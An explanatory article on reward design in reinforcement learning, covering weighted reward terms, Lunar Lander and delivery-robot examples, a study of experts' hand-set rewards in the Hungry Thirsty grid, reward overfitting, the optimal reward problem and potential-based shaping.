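# Automatic reward design and reward learning in reinforcement learning

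## Reward functions built from weighted terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, calculated with a formula that a person usually writes. In robotics, driving and games, the formula is mostly a sum of terms, such as progress made or energy used, each multiplied by a weight. Engineers have usually set the weights by hand, repeatedly training an agent, watching what it does and changing a weight. Automatic reward design is the study of methods that set the weights, or write the terms themselves, with less manual work.

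### How an agent learns from reward

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings (for a delivery robot, its position, speed and battery level) and takes an action. The surroundings then move to a new state, often with some randomness, and the agent receives a reward. The rule by which the agent chooses actions is its policy, written π(a|s): the probability of action a in state s. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, because the sum multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, define the aim of training as finding the policy π that maximises

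J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ],

where E stands for the average over all the randomness involved. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 that arrives after 200 steps adds only about 13 to the return.

Many training algorithms rest on the policy gradient. The policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. The agent runs some episodes, and the algorithm then pushes up the probability of each action the agent took, in proportion to the return of that episode. Probabilities must sum to one, so actions from poor episodes lose ground to actions from good ones. In symbols,

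∇J(θ) = E[ G · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ],

where G is the return of the episode and ∇ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action aₜ more likely. The raw estimate is noisy, since returns vary a lot from one episode to the next, and practical algorithms steady it with a learned prediction of the return. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, name two algorithms with such a prediction, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), as the dominant choices in recent driving research.

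### Why rewards become sums

The obvious reward for a delivery robot is 1 when the parcel arrives and 0 at every other step, which is called a sparse reward. If no episode in a batch reaches the door, every G in the policy gradient formula is zero. The update is then also zero, so the robot learns nothing, even from attempts that came close. An untrained policy acts nearly at random, and if the route takes 20 correct choices between left and right, random choices get all of them right about once in a million attempts.

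A dense reward gives the agent information at most steps. The simplest fix that Yu and colleagues describe replaces a reward for reaching the goal with minus the distance to the goal, so that every metre gained raises the reward. Driving researchers have tried many versions of this. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes one project that adds rewards at 40% and 60% of the route, and others that reward speed or distance covered at every step. A car rewarded for speed earns that reward even when it drives away from its destination, so the designer adds another term to correct for that, a penalty for collisions, and perhaps one for harsh braking.

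Hints are only half the story, because most tasks really do have several aims. Abouelazm and colleagues sort the driving terms they found into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and no amount of clever hinting would reduce these to one. The training algorithm nevertheless needs a single number to rank one episode above another. The usual way to get it is a weighted sum,

R = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + wₙ·rₙ,

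in which each rᵢ is a reward term and each wᵢ its weight. Addition carries over from single steps to whole episodes: if Gᵢ is the discounted total of term i, then the return is w₁·G₁ + … + wₙ·Gₙ. This makes it possible to reason about a weight by looking at episode totals. It also follows that doubling every weight doubles every return and changes no ranking, so only the ratios between weights affect which policy is best. (The overall size can still affect how well a given algorithm learns.)

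The number of terms varies widely. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) counts two to four in the standard simulated-robot tasks built on the MuJoCo physics engine. Rewards for teaching humanoid robots to walk have often had more than 20, according to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), which reports robust walking with fewer than ten and notes that a shorter list is easier to tune. Long lists are still used, as in *Shape Your Body* (2026), a paper on designing robot bodies whose locomotion reward has 23 numbered terms.

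### A real case: Lunar Lander

Lunar Lander is a small simulation, long a standard test for learning algorithms, in which a spacecraft must settle on a pad between two flags. The agent sees eight numbers (position, velocity, angle, rate of turn, and whether each leg touches the ground). In the basic version it can fire the main engine, fire either side engine, or do nothing. Muslimani and colleagues write its reward as a sum of eight terms with these default weights:

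| Term | Weight | When it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in distance to the pad | −100 | every step |
| Change in speed | −100 | every step |
| Change in tilt | −100 | every step |
| Change in number of legs on the ground | 10 | every step |
| Side engine firing | −0.03 | every frame of firing |
| Main engine firing | −0.3 | every frame of firing |
| Crash | −100 | once, at the end |
| Safe landing | 100 | once, at the end |

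According to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* documentation page, an episode counts as solved at 200 points, and the final plus or minus 100 replaces that step's reward instead of adding to it. The craft earns the landing bonus by coming to rest anywhere, on the pad or off it, so no term specifically rewards landing on the pad. Only the distance term makes the pad worth more than the ground next to it.

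The designer also chooses whether to add the terms up. *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a variant of the game in MO-Gymnasium, returns four separate numbers (the outcome, the combined hints, and fuel for each type of engine) for the user to combine.

### A delivery robot with three behaviours

A smaller example is easier to follow by hand. Suppose a delivery robot can learn only three behaviours. With behaviour A, it drives fast, delivers 95% of its parcels and uses 10 units of energy per trip. With B, it drives gently, delivers 80% and uses 4 units. With C, it stands still, delivers nothing and uses no energy. The reward is 1 for a delivery minus w times the energy used, without discounting, so the expected returns are 0.95 − 10w for A, 0.80 − 4w for B, and 0 for C.

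| Behaviour | Success | Energy | Return at w = 0.01 | Return at w = 0.1 | Return at w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10 | 0.85 | −0.05 | −2.05 |
| B | 80% | 4 | 0.76 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| C | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B have equal returns when 0.95 − 10w = 0.80 − 4w, at w = 0.025. B and C have equal returns when 0.80 = 4w, at w = 0.2. So A is best for weights below 0.025, B from 0.025 to 0.2, and C above 0.2.

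With the weight w set to 0.01, saving one unit of energy counts as much as gaining one percentage point of success. Switching from A to B saves 6 units of energy but lowers the success rate by 15 points, or 2.5 points per unit, so B scores higher than A only when w is above 0.025. Raising w from 0.024 to 0.026 therefore lowers the success rate of the best behaviour from 95% to 80%. Between switching points, w has no effect on the best behaviour, so a designer could raise it from 0.03 to 0.19 without changing what the robot does.

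These thresholds also depend on which behaviours are available. If B becomes impossible, perhaps because a new motor cannot run at low speed, the best behaviour switches directly from A to C at w = 0.095. A weight of 0.15, which used to produce a gentle robot with 80% success, now produces one that never moves, even though the reward function is unchanged.

Something similar can happen within a single training run. Suppose the robot's first attempts succeed 5% of the time and use 10 units of energy. At w = 0.02 they earn 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15, which is worse than standing still. The learning algorithm may then settle on C without discovering A, which would earn 0.75. Varying the strength of the penalties during training can reduce this risk. The reward in *Shape Your Body* multiplies the penalties by a curriculum coefficient between 0 and 1, and also stops them from pulling the main part of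 the reward below zero.

### Scale and frequency

The size of a weight can only be interpreted alongside the unit of the term it multiplies. If the delivery robot's engineers record energy in units a thousand times smaller, A uses 10,000 and B uses 4,000, and the switching points drop to 0.000025 and 0.0002. For the same reason, a term with a tiny weight doesn't necessarily have little influence. In *Shape Your Body*, the weight on joints straying from their normal position is 20, and the weight on joint acceleration is 0.000005, four million times smaller. Both terms are averages of squares, so if every joint sits 0.1 radians from its normal position, the penalty is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. If every joint accelerates at 200 radians per second squared, the penalty is 0.000005 × 40,000, which is also 0.2.

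A sum with no explicit weights has the same issue. The units and sizes of its terms seem to set priorities by accident. Abouelazm and colleagues instead criticise the many driving rewards of this kind for setting no priorities among their aims, but their review also observes that the meaning of a collision penalty depends heavily on the size of the other rewards.

Some designers first bring the terms to a common scale. In *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026), where a robot learns to copy recorded motions, each tracking term has the form exp(−error²/σ²), which equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The five tracking terms have weights of 0.5 or 1, and staying upright has a weight of 1, so the reward for a perfect step is at most 5.5. A single joint outside its permitted range subtracts 10, more than all the positive reward available in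 that step. With this scaling, designers must also choose the σ values. For body position, σ is 0.3, so an error of 0.3 cuts the term to 37% of its maximum.

How often a term applies matters because the return adds up the rewards from every step. In Lunar Lander, firing the main engine has a weight of 0.3 and landing has a weight of 100, but the engine penalty applies on every frame of firing. According to a comment in the game's source code, *lunar_lander.py*, a simple hand-written controller loses about 30 points to this penalty during a landing, which is equivalent to two seconds of full thrust at 50 frames a second. An agent that kept the main engine at full power for the whole 1,000-step limit would lose 300 points, three times the landing bonus.

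The distance term also applies at every step, but it counts only the change since the previous step, so over an episode the intermediate values cancel and the total depends on where the craft starts and ends. Based on the constants in the code, the craft starts about 1.4 distance units from the pad, so reaching the pad is worth about 140 points by any route, and drifting back and forth earns nothing extra. Discounting changes the balance again. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Muslimani and colleagues used for this game, the bonus for landing at step 200 is worth about 13 points at the start of the episode, while fuel burnt in the opening frames counts nearly in full.

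A small penalty applied at every step can add up to more than a large penalty applied once. Abouelazm and colleagues describe an example from Knox and others in which a car is stuck behind a stationary obstacle. If the car loses 1 point for each step without progress and 100 for a collision, waiting more than 100 steps loses more points than crashing. An agent that maximises return may well crash, although no human driver weighs delay against collision that way. The total penalty also depends on the control rate. A robot that makes 100 decisions a second collects twice as many per-step penalties as one that makes 50, for the same movement. The humanoid and locomotion rewards described above both multiply their weights by the length of a time step, which keeps the total per second steady.

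### Where the weights can come from

In practice, a designer can find out which behaviours are available only by training, which is slow. Choosing w for the delivery robot would be easy if the designer already had the table of A, B and C. Practitioners asked by Muslimani and colleagues to tune Lunar Lander's eight weights changed them between 44 and 50 times on average, even without training between attempts. Automatic methods replace some of this work with information from a specific source, and they differ mainly in which source they use.

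The designer can choose the weights using a task measure, the score by which the finished policy will be judged. A program trains the robot under many different weights, or adjusts the weights during training, and keeps whatever scores best. If the measure is the share of parcels delivered, the search ends at a weight below 0.025 and the robot learns A. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) applies this method to Lunar Lander. It adjusts the weights on distance, leg contact, speed and tilt, along with one factor for the overall scale, but treats fuel use as a fixed physical quantity.

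A designer who doesn't know a good exchange rate can often set a limit instead, such as an average of at most 5 units of energy per trip. The algorithm then adjusts the weight w during training, raising it while the robot exceeds the limit and lowering it when the robot uses less.

Human judgements are a third source. If someone watches the three behaviours and prefers B to A, their w is above 0.025, assuming this form of reward fits their preferences at all. If they also prefer B to C, w is below 0.2, so two answers are enough to bound it on both sides. Demonstrations can serve the same purpose. Abouelazm and colleagues describe methods that infer the weights from recordings of expert drivers, though these methods require heavy computation and varied data.

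Finally, a language model can use information from its training text. Yu and colleagues list work in which such models write reward functions directly, and other work in which they make the comparisons that a person would otherwise make. The training text can be expected to contain enough information to infer that a delivery robot that never moves is useless, but until this particular robot has been trained, the model has no way to determine that the gentle behaviour uses 4 units of energy and the fast one 10.

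## Stating the goal separately from the reward, and why hand-set weights fail

The designer needs to write down the task measure before anyone sets a weight, by hand or automatically, and keep it separate from the mix of terms the agent trains on. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) quotes the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, on what a reward should communicate: "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". The paper's survey and experiments suggest that few designers work this way, and that hand-set rewards often fail even in very small problems.

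Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the example of an agent that should reach a goal square on a grid as fast as possible. If the reward is −1 for every step until it arrives, the return is minus the travel time, so maximising the return means getting there as fast as possible. If the reward is instead +1 for every step towards the goal, the return counts approaching steps, and an agent that steps away and back forever collects more than one that arrives. Knox recommends first writing a reward whose total is easy to interpret, then putting any hints to guide the agent in a second function. The designer can then plot both totals during training and notice when only the one with hints is rising.

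Driving researchers have mostly not stated the goal separately from the reward. Knox and his co-authors took nine published driving rewards and compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. For example, if a car earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and then loses 1 for crashing, it finishes with 3 points, while the parked car has 0. Eight of the papers they studied in detail used shaping rewards, and none of the eight explicitly separated those hints from the true goal.

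Ranking individual outcomes correctly isn't enough either. Suppose success is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked. A designer who would rather keep such a car parked needs a crash penalty above 90.

### Trial and error in practice

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the previous year, drawn from two large companies' AI research divisions and two US universities. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error, and only 10 had started by specifying a performance objective for the task. Fifteen had used intuition about how the agent would learn, and 15 had started from somebody else's reward (people could give several answers). The sample is small, but all eight teams of driving researchers that described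 their process to Knox had also used trial and error.

In the same survey, seven practitioners had changed the reward to close a loophole they had seen the agent exploit. Thirteen had changed it because learning had stalled at a poor level, and 11 had responded to a stall by changing the algorithm or its settings. Closing a loophole corrects the statement of the task, while changing the reward to get past a stall helps one particular learner. A designer who makes both kinds of change to the same weights can't later tell which numbers express the goal.

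### Thirty experts and four weights

Booth and colleagues watched the process directly using Hungry Thirsty, a small simulated grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. At each of 200 steps, the agent moves, eats or drinks. Eating removes hunger for one step, but works only at the food and when the agent isn't thirsty. Drinking at the water removes thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each later step. The task measure is the number of steps the agent spends without hunger.

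The reward consists of four numbers, one for each condition the agent can be in, in the order [hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]. These numbers are the weights in a sum of four terms, each equal to 1 in its own condition and 0 otherwise. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] reproduces the task measure exactly.

Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, 17 of them PhD students, each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and the algorithm's settings. They knew that the food and water would appear in random corners. The designers of the ten best agents received a bonus. The software plotted each agent's task measure next to its return under the designer's own reward. Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. Of the participants, 97% added hints to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1] without them.

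Booth and colleagues then used value iteration, which calculates a near-optimal policy from a full description of the environment, to estimate the best policy under each submitted reward. They compared the results with the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) led to equally good policies. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 (47%) did, and even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing with the other 16. A bad learning algorithm can't explain these failures, because the test involved no trial-and-error learning.

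### Why rating conditions one by one misleads

Most of the experts (83%) talked about ranking the four conditions by how good they are. One of them, P25, ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty as best and gave it a reward of 1, and ranked being both as worst and gave it −1. P25 considered being only hungry better than being only thirsty, and gave them 0.3 and −0.35 respectively.

These numbers look reasonable for a single step, but the agent maximises its total reward over 200 steps and can choose how long to stay in each condition. If it stands at the water and keeps drinking, it is hungry but not thirsty and earns 0.3 at every step.

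Standing at the water earns more under P25's reward than a trip to food nine steps away, the longest distance on P25's grid. If the agent arrives before it gets thirsty, eats for ten steps (roughly the average before thirst returns) and walks back hungry and thirsty, the trip earns 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 over 28 steps. Standing at the water for 28 steps earns 8.4. Most trips go worse, since the agent has only about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty. Under [0, 0, 1, 1], the same trip earns 10 and waiting at the water earns nothing. Booth and colleagues confirm that the best policy for P25's reward is to drink indefinitely.

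Participant P23 submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which worked in adjacent corners but failed in opposite ones. By the same rough arithmetic, when food is three steps away, a 16-step trip earns about 11.4 and waiting earns 8. When food is nine steps away, a lucky trip and waiting both earn about 14, so the risk of an unlucky trip makes waiting better on average. Distance moves the switching point here, much as losing the gentle behaviour did for the delivery robot. P23 had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go", but still submitted 0.5 for it. Only about 30% of the experts ever mentioned that rewards add up over time.

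### Rewards that suit only one learner

A reward can also describe the task correctly and still work only with the algorithm its designer happened to use. Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data and fails on new data. They define a learning context as everything in training except the reward: the algorithm, its settings and the environment. Write M(r, D) for the average task measure of policies trained with reward r in contexts D. A reward r₁ is overfitted to the contexts D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

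M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁), but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D),

where D is a wider range of contexts. In words, r₁ wins where the designer tested it and loses elsewhere.

To measure how common this could be, they gave each of the four numbers in the Hungry Thirsty reward one of nine values between −1 and 1. They removed the rewards that obviously favour staying at the water, which left 5,196. For each reward, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated future reward for each action in each state. They then ranked the rewards by total steps without hunger during training, and repeated the ranking with different settings.

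Kendall's tau compares two such rankings by taking the share of pairs that are in the same order in both and subtracting the share that are in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

| Settings compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

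Even at 0.12, two settings agree on which of two rewards is better only 56% of the time, excluding ties. Some rewards performed very differently across settings. In 1,000 further runs, the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] produced about 94,000 steps without hunger with a discount factor of 0.8, and about 13,000 with 0.99.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The discount factor is part of the return, so changing it can change which policy is best, and some of the disagreement may not come from learning. The learning rate comparison doesn't have this flaw, and its tau is still only 0.11. Ten runs per reward also give a noisy ranking, and noise biases tau towards zero.

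Even when tau is low across thousands of rewards, a few of them can do well in many settings. The top reward at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. When Booth and colleagues retested it 1,000 times, it did slightly better at a discount factor of 0.5, and clearly better at 0.8, than the rewards that had originally come first there. Its values depend only on hunger, so it is the task measure rescaled, with a constant subtracted. At the higher learning rate, another reward clearly beat it.

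Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. This test used four algorithms and 107 expert-written rewards, all of them correct in easy layouts. Tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With so few rewards, most of these values are too uncertain to distinguish a weak relationship from none, but some rewards performed very differently across algorithms. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] averaged 232,055 steps without hunger with DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and 107 steps with A2C, a policy-gradient method. For both A2C and PPO, the best of the 107 rewards was [0, 0, 1, 1], the plain task measure.

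Most of the experts also overfitted by the study's main criterion. Among the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in easy layouts, 15 had abandoned a reward that beat their final choice by a wide margin with at least one of three standard algorithms. Participant P20 had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which averaged 138,092 with DDQN, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which averaged 1,031. This criterion is easy to meet, since the final choice has to do much worse with only one of the three algorithms. When Booth and colleagues averaged over all three instead, 11 of 24 experts had overfitted. The study also covers only one small world, and most participants were students who had an hour for the task.

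Overfitting a reward to one algorithm matters most when researchers compare algorithms. If a team tunes the reward weights with PPO and then finds that SAC does worse on the same reward, the result may reflect the tuning. Booth and colleagues therefore advise defining the reward twice, once as a fixed statement of the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. One way to test a finished reward for overfitting is to retrain with a second algorithm.

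### The optimal reward problem

If the training reward is a setting of the learner, a designer can look for its best value as with any other setting. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this idea a precise form, which Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, call the optimal reward problem. It starts from a learner, a set R of candidate rewards, a range of environments and a task measure M. The optimal reward is

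r* = the r in R that maximises E[ M(h) ],

where h is the full history of the learner's behaviour as it adapts to an environment, using r as its reward. The average E runs over the environments and over chance. The learner never needs to see M. The designer uses M only to compare the histories that different rewards produce.

Singh and colleagues tried this in the original version of Hungry Thirsty, where the agent lives through 75,000 steps without a restart. They tested 3,240 rewards exhaustively, and the best was [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5]. Water never counts towards the task measure, yet this reward makes being hungry and thirsty 0.04 worse per step than being hungry alone. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward penalized thirst in this way. Only a narrow range of penalties helped, because when the penalty was too large, the agent kept itself from being thirsty and ate too rarely.

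This seems to conflict with Booth and colleagues' result that the plain task measure was best for PPO and A2C, but r* depends on the algorithm, the agent's lifetime and the candidate rewards, all of which differ between the two studies. An optimal reward is by definition tuned to its learner, which is an advantage unless the learner will be replaced, in which case the reward is overfitted.

Training on a reward other than the task measure can improve performance on the task measure, as the delivery robot shows. At an energy weight of 0.02, its clumsy first attempts earned less than standing still, so it could stop exploring before it discovered the fast behaviour A. Suppose the task measure uses that weight, but the robot trains with a weight of 0.004. The same attempts now earn 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01, slightly more than standing still, so the robot can keep exploring and reach A. A learner able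 to compare all three behaviours from the start would choose A under either weight.

The easier reward can be worth using even when it favours the wrong behaviour. If the measure subtracts 0.03 per unit of energy, the gentle behaviour B scores 0.68 and A scores 0.65. Training with a penalty of 0.004 leads to A, whose score is slightly lower than B's but far higher than that of a robot that never moves.

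Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this explanation by varying the learner's limits. Their agent searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, and whenever it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The task measure is the number of worms eaten. The agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and the worm can be up to eight steps away. An agent that plans fewer steps than that often finds no reward in its plans, so it moves at random. The researchers added a second reward term for actions the agent hasn't recently taken in the same place, and searched for the best weights on the two terms.

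The tuned reward helped at intermediate planning depths, sometimes as much as two more steps of planning would. It made no difference at depth zero, where the agent doesn't plan, or at depth eight and above, where the agent can always foresee a meal. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a separate training reward.

In a second experiment the agent could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it couldn't see the worm until it reached it and couldn't remember which corridors it had already found empty. Over 116,000 steps, it ate about one worm when trained on the true reward and about 8,700 with the tuned reward. An agent moving at random ate about 700, and one with a proper memory ate about 13,400. Most of the tuned weight was on the novelty term (0.989, against 0.147 for eating), so someone who saw only the weights would badly misjudge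 what the designer wanted.

Some useful reward terms have no immediate connection to the goal. Singh and colleagues also placed an agent among boxes that contained food only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function they found rewarded opening boxes from the start, so the agent had already learned to open them when the food appeared.

The definition of the optimal reward doesn't include a method for finding it. These early studies trained an agent for each candidate reward, while two-level gradient methods adjust the reward weights as the policy learns.

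### What a person still has to supply

A person usually chooses every part of the definition of r* except r* itself. These choices are unusually easy to see in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), because Metoyer published his plan before running the search. His agents solve small puzzles with keys, doors and boxes. The search adjusts a bonus that is added to the task's own reward and depends on four kinds of event.

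| Input | Delivery robot | Metoyer's search |
|---|---|---|
| Task measure | Share of parcels delivered | Average success rate over the course of training |
| Candidate terms | Delivery, energy | New view, picking up, dropping, opening or closing |
| Allowed ranges | Energy weight from 0 to 0.3 | Each event's weight from −1 to 1, with limits on two further settings |
| Learning algorithm | PPO, for a fixed number of episodes | PPO, for about 2 million steps |
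| Training environments | The streets around one depot | Two puzzles |

The choice in each row can determine the result before the search begins. If the robot's designer allows only energy weights above 0.2, every candidate produces a robot that stands still. If fast driving damages flower beds and no term or measure accounts for that damage, the search does not select against it.

Automatic methods still depend on expert knowledge, though largely not for the exact size of the weights. In a further experiment, Sorg and colleagues expected certain weights to be positive and others negative, but had no clear idea of their sizes, which the search found. The sizes did not need to be very precise, since rounding the three weights to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 barely reduced performance in either of two test worlds. Expert knowledge mattered most in the choice of reward terms, which the researchers had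 designed around the agent's known weaknesses.

Metoyer's results support the same conclusion. On a puzzle not used in the search, the reward his search found beat both the task's own reward and a standard novelty bonus. But agents trained with it solved the puzzle in only 4 of 20 runs, compared with all 20 for an older hand-designed reward. The older reward's terms were made for that puzzle, counting only picking up keys and opening the door that starts locked. On another puzzle, where the older reward had to use general events, the searched reward did better. The two rewards also differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the choice of terms.

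The training environments matter just as much. Metoyer retrained agents with the searched reward after adding a free action that let them collect the bonus without making progress. Average success over training fell from 0.83 to 0.14. The action hadn't existed during the search, so the search couldn't select against rewards that agents could exploit with it.

Methods based on language models shift some of this work but don't remove it. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of such methods, the model typically starts from a written task description and information about the environment, often its source code. Some methods then receive a benchmark score for each trained policy. Others have a second model judge images of the behaviour instead, but someone must still choose that model and decide what to show it.

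The task measure is the hardest input to check, because the other choices are judged against it. The same comparison included 67 learned policies for making simulated humanoid robots walk or crawl. Nine of them reached at least 75% of the benchmark's own score, and the two human raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand that scored about as well, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. A search that used only this score would therefore not favor walking over hopping or rocking.

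## Reward changes that provably keep the best behaviour

Hints can help an agent learn, but they can also change which policy is best, as happened with many of the experts' rewards in Hungry Thirsty. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described potential-based reward shaping, a family of hints that leaves the set of best policies unchanged. This property is called policy invariance. In automatic reward design, their theorem distinguishes weights that a program can change freely from weights that redefine the task.

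### A bonus the agent can collect forever

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, quotes an early failure of ordinary hints. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

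The delivery robot can do the same on a very short route. Suppose it is two steps from the door, arriving gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. The designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for every step that brings the robot closer. Driving straight to the door gives a return of 0.3 + 0.9 × (0.3 + 1) = 1.47. If the robot steps forward and back forever, it gets the bonus on every second step, for a return of 0.3 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.3 / 0.19 ≈ 1.58. This is higher than 1.47, so the best policy never delivers the parcel.

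Potential-based shaping charges the robot for stepping back. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Let Φ be −0.3 times the distance to the door, so it is −0.6 at the start, −0.3 one step from the door and 0 at the door. The first step forward earns 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.6 = 0.33, and the second earns 0.3. Stepping back earns 0.9 × (−0.6) + 0.3 = −0.24.

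| Path | Return without hints | With 0.3 per step closer | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the door | 0.90 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| Back and forth forever | 0 | 1.58 | 0.60 |
| Standing still at the start | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

Every path gains the same 0.6 from the potential, so delivering the parcel still beats the alternatives by 0.9.

### Why every path gains the same amount

Over T steps, the discounted extra rewards are

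[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)].

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step. Only the two ends of the sum survive:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The policy does not affect the starting state s₀, so if the other term disappears, shaping adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to the return of every policy from that start. The whole ranking of policies then stays the same, and Klassen notes that near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

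In a task that never ends, the other term, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinks towards zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, as *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) assumes. In a task that ends, the final state must have a potential of zero for the term to disappear. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example where this condition is not met. An agent chooses between two goals with rewards of 0 and 100, but the designer has given them potentials of 1,000 and 10 respectively. From a state with potential 0, entering the first goal gives a shaped reward of 1000γ and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the goal with a reward of 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

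Setting the final potential to zero solves the problem. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but this doesn't solve it, because the same gap in potential can occur one step before the goals. The final potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts an episode short. The state the agent is in at that point counts as final for that episode, even if its potential is not zero in other episodes.

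### What the converse rules out

Ng and his colleagues also proved a converse. As *Robusta* (2021) restates it, if a shaping reward can't be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then for some environment and task reward, no policy that is best with the shaping is best without it. Such a shaping reward may still be harmless in the designer's own task.

In the two-step example, a bonus of 0.2 for each step closer to the door is harmless. Driving to the door returns 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.28, and going back and forth returns 0.2 / 0.19 = 1.05. If the reward at the door is 0.5 instead of 1, driving there returns only 0.83, so the robot goes back and forth and never arrives. A designer has to know something about the task to use such a bonus safely, but not to use a potential.

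Jenner and colleagues prove that even when the designer knows certain moves are impossible, such as driving through a wall, potentials are still the only additive hints that are safe in every environment consistent with that knowledge. Their proof assumes that wherever a state could lead to two different next states, different actions could lead to them.

With complete knowledge of the environment, the choice is wider. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe every reward change that keeps the best policies in one known environment. The new reward R₂ is acceptable if there is a function Ψ of the state such that, for every state and action,

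E[ R₂ + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when the action was already one of the best. Here Ψ acts as the value of each state under the new reward. The catch is that checking this condition requires knowing the best actions, which are what training is supposed to find. Skalse and colleagues also point out that real algorithms often stop short of the best policy, so it may be wiser to preserve the entire ranking. Potential-based shaping does so, while many of the other changes they describe preserve only the top.

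### Which weights a program can change safely

If a program multiplies a potential-based term by a constant weight η, the result is still potential-based, because

η(γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)) = γ(ηΦ(s′)) − ηΦ(s).

Multiplying a potential-based shaping term by a constant η changes its potential from Φ to ηΦ, so the best policies stay the same. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) proves the same result through action values, the returns an agent can expect after each action. The weighted term subtracts ηΦ(s) from every action value in state s, so the best action stays best. A program can therefore safely try any constant η, even a negative one, as far as the best policies are concerned, but a poor choice can still ruin learning.

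Changing the energy weight in the delivery robot's reward can change which of A, B or C is best, because energy use depends on how the robot drives. A potential can't replace the weight, because it adds the same amount to all three returns.

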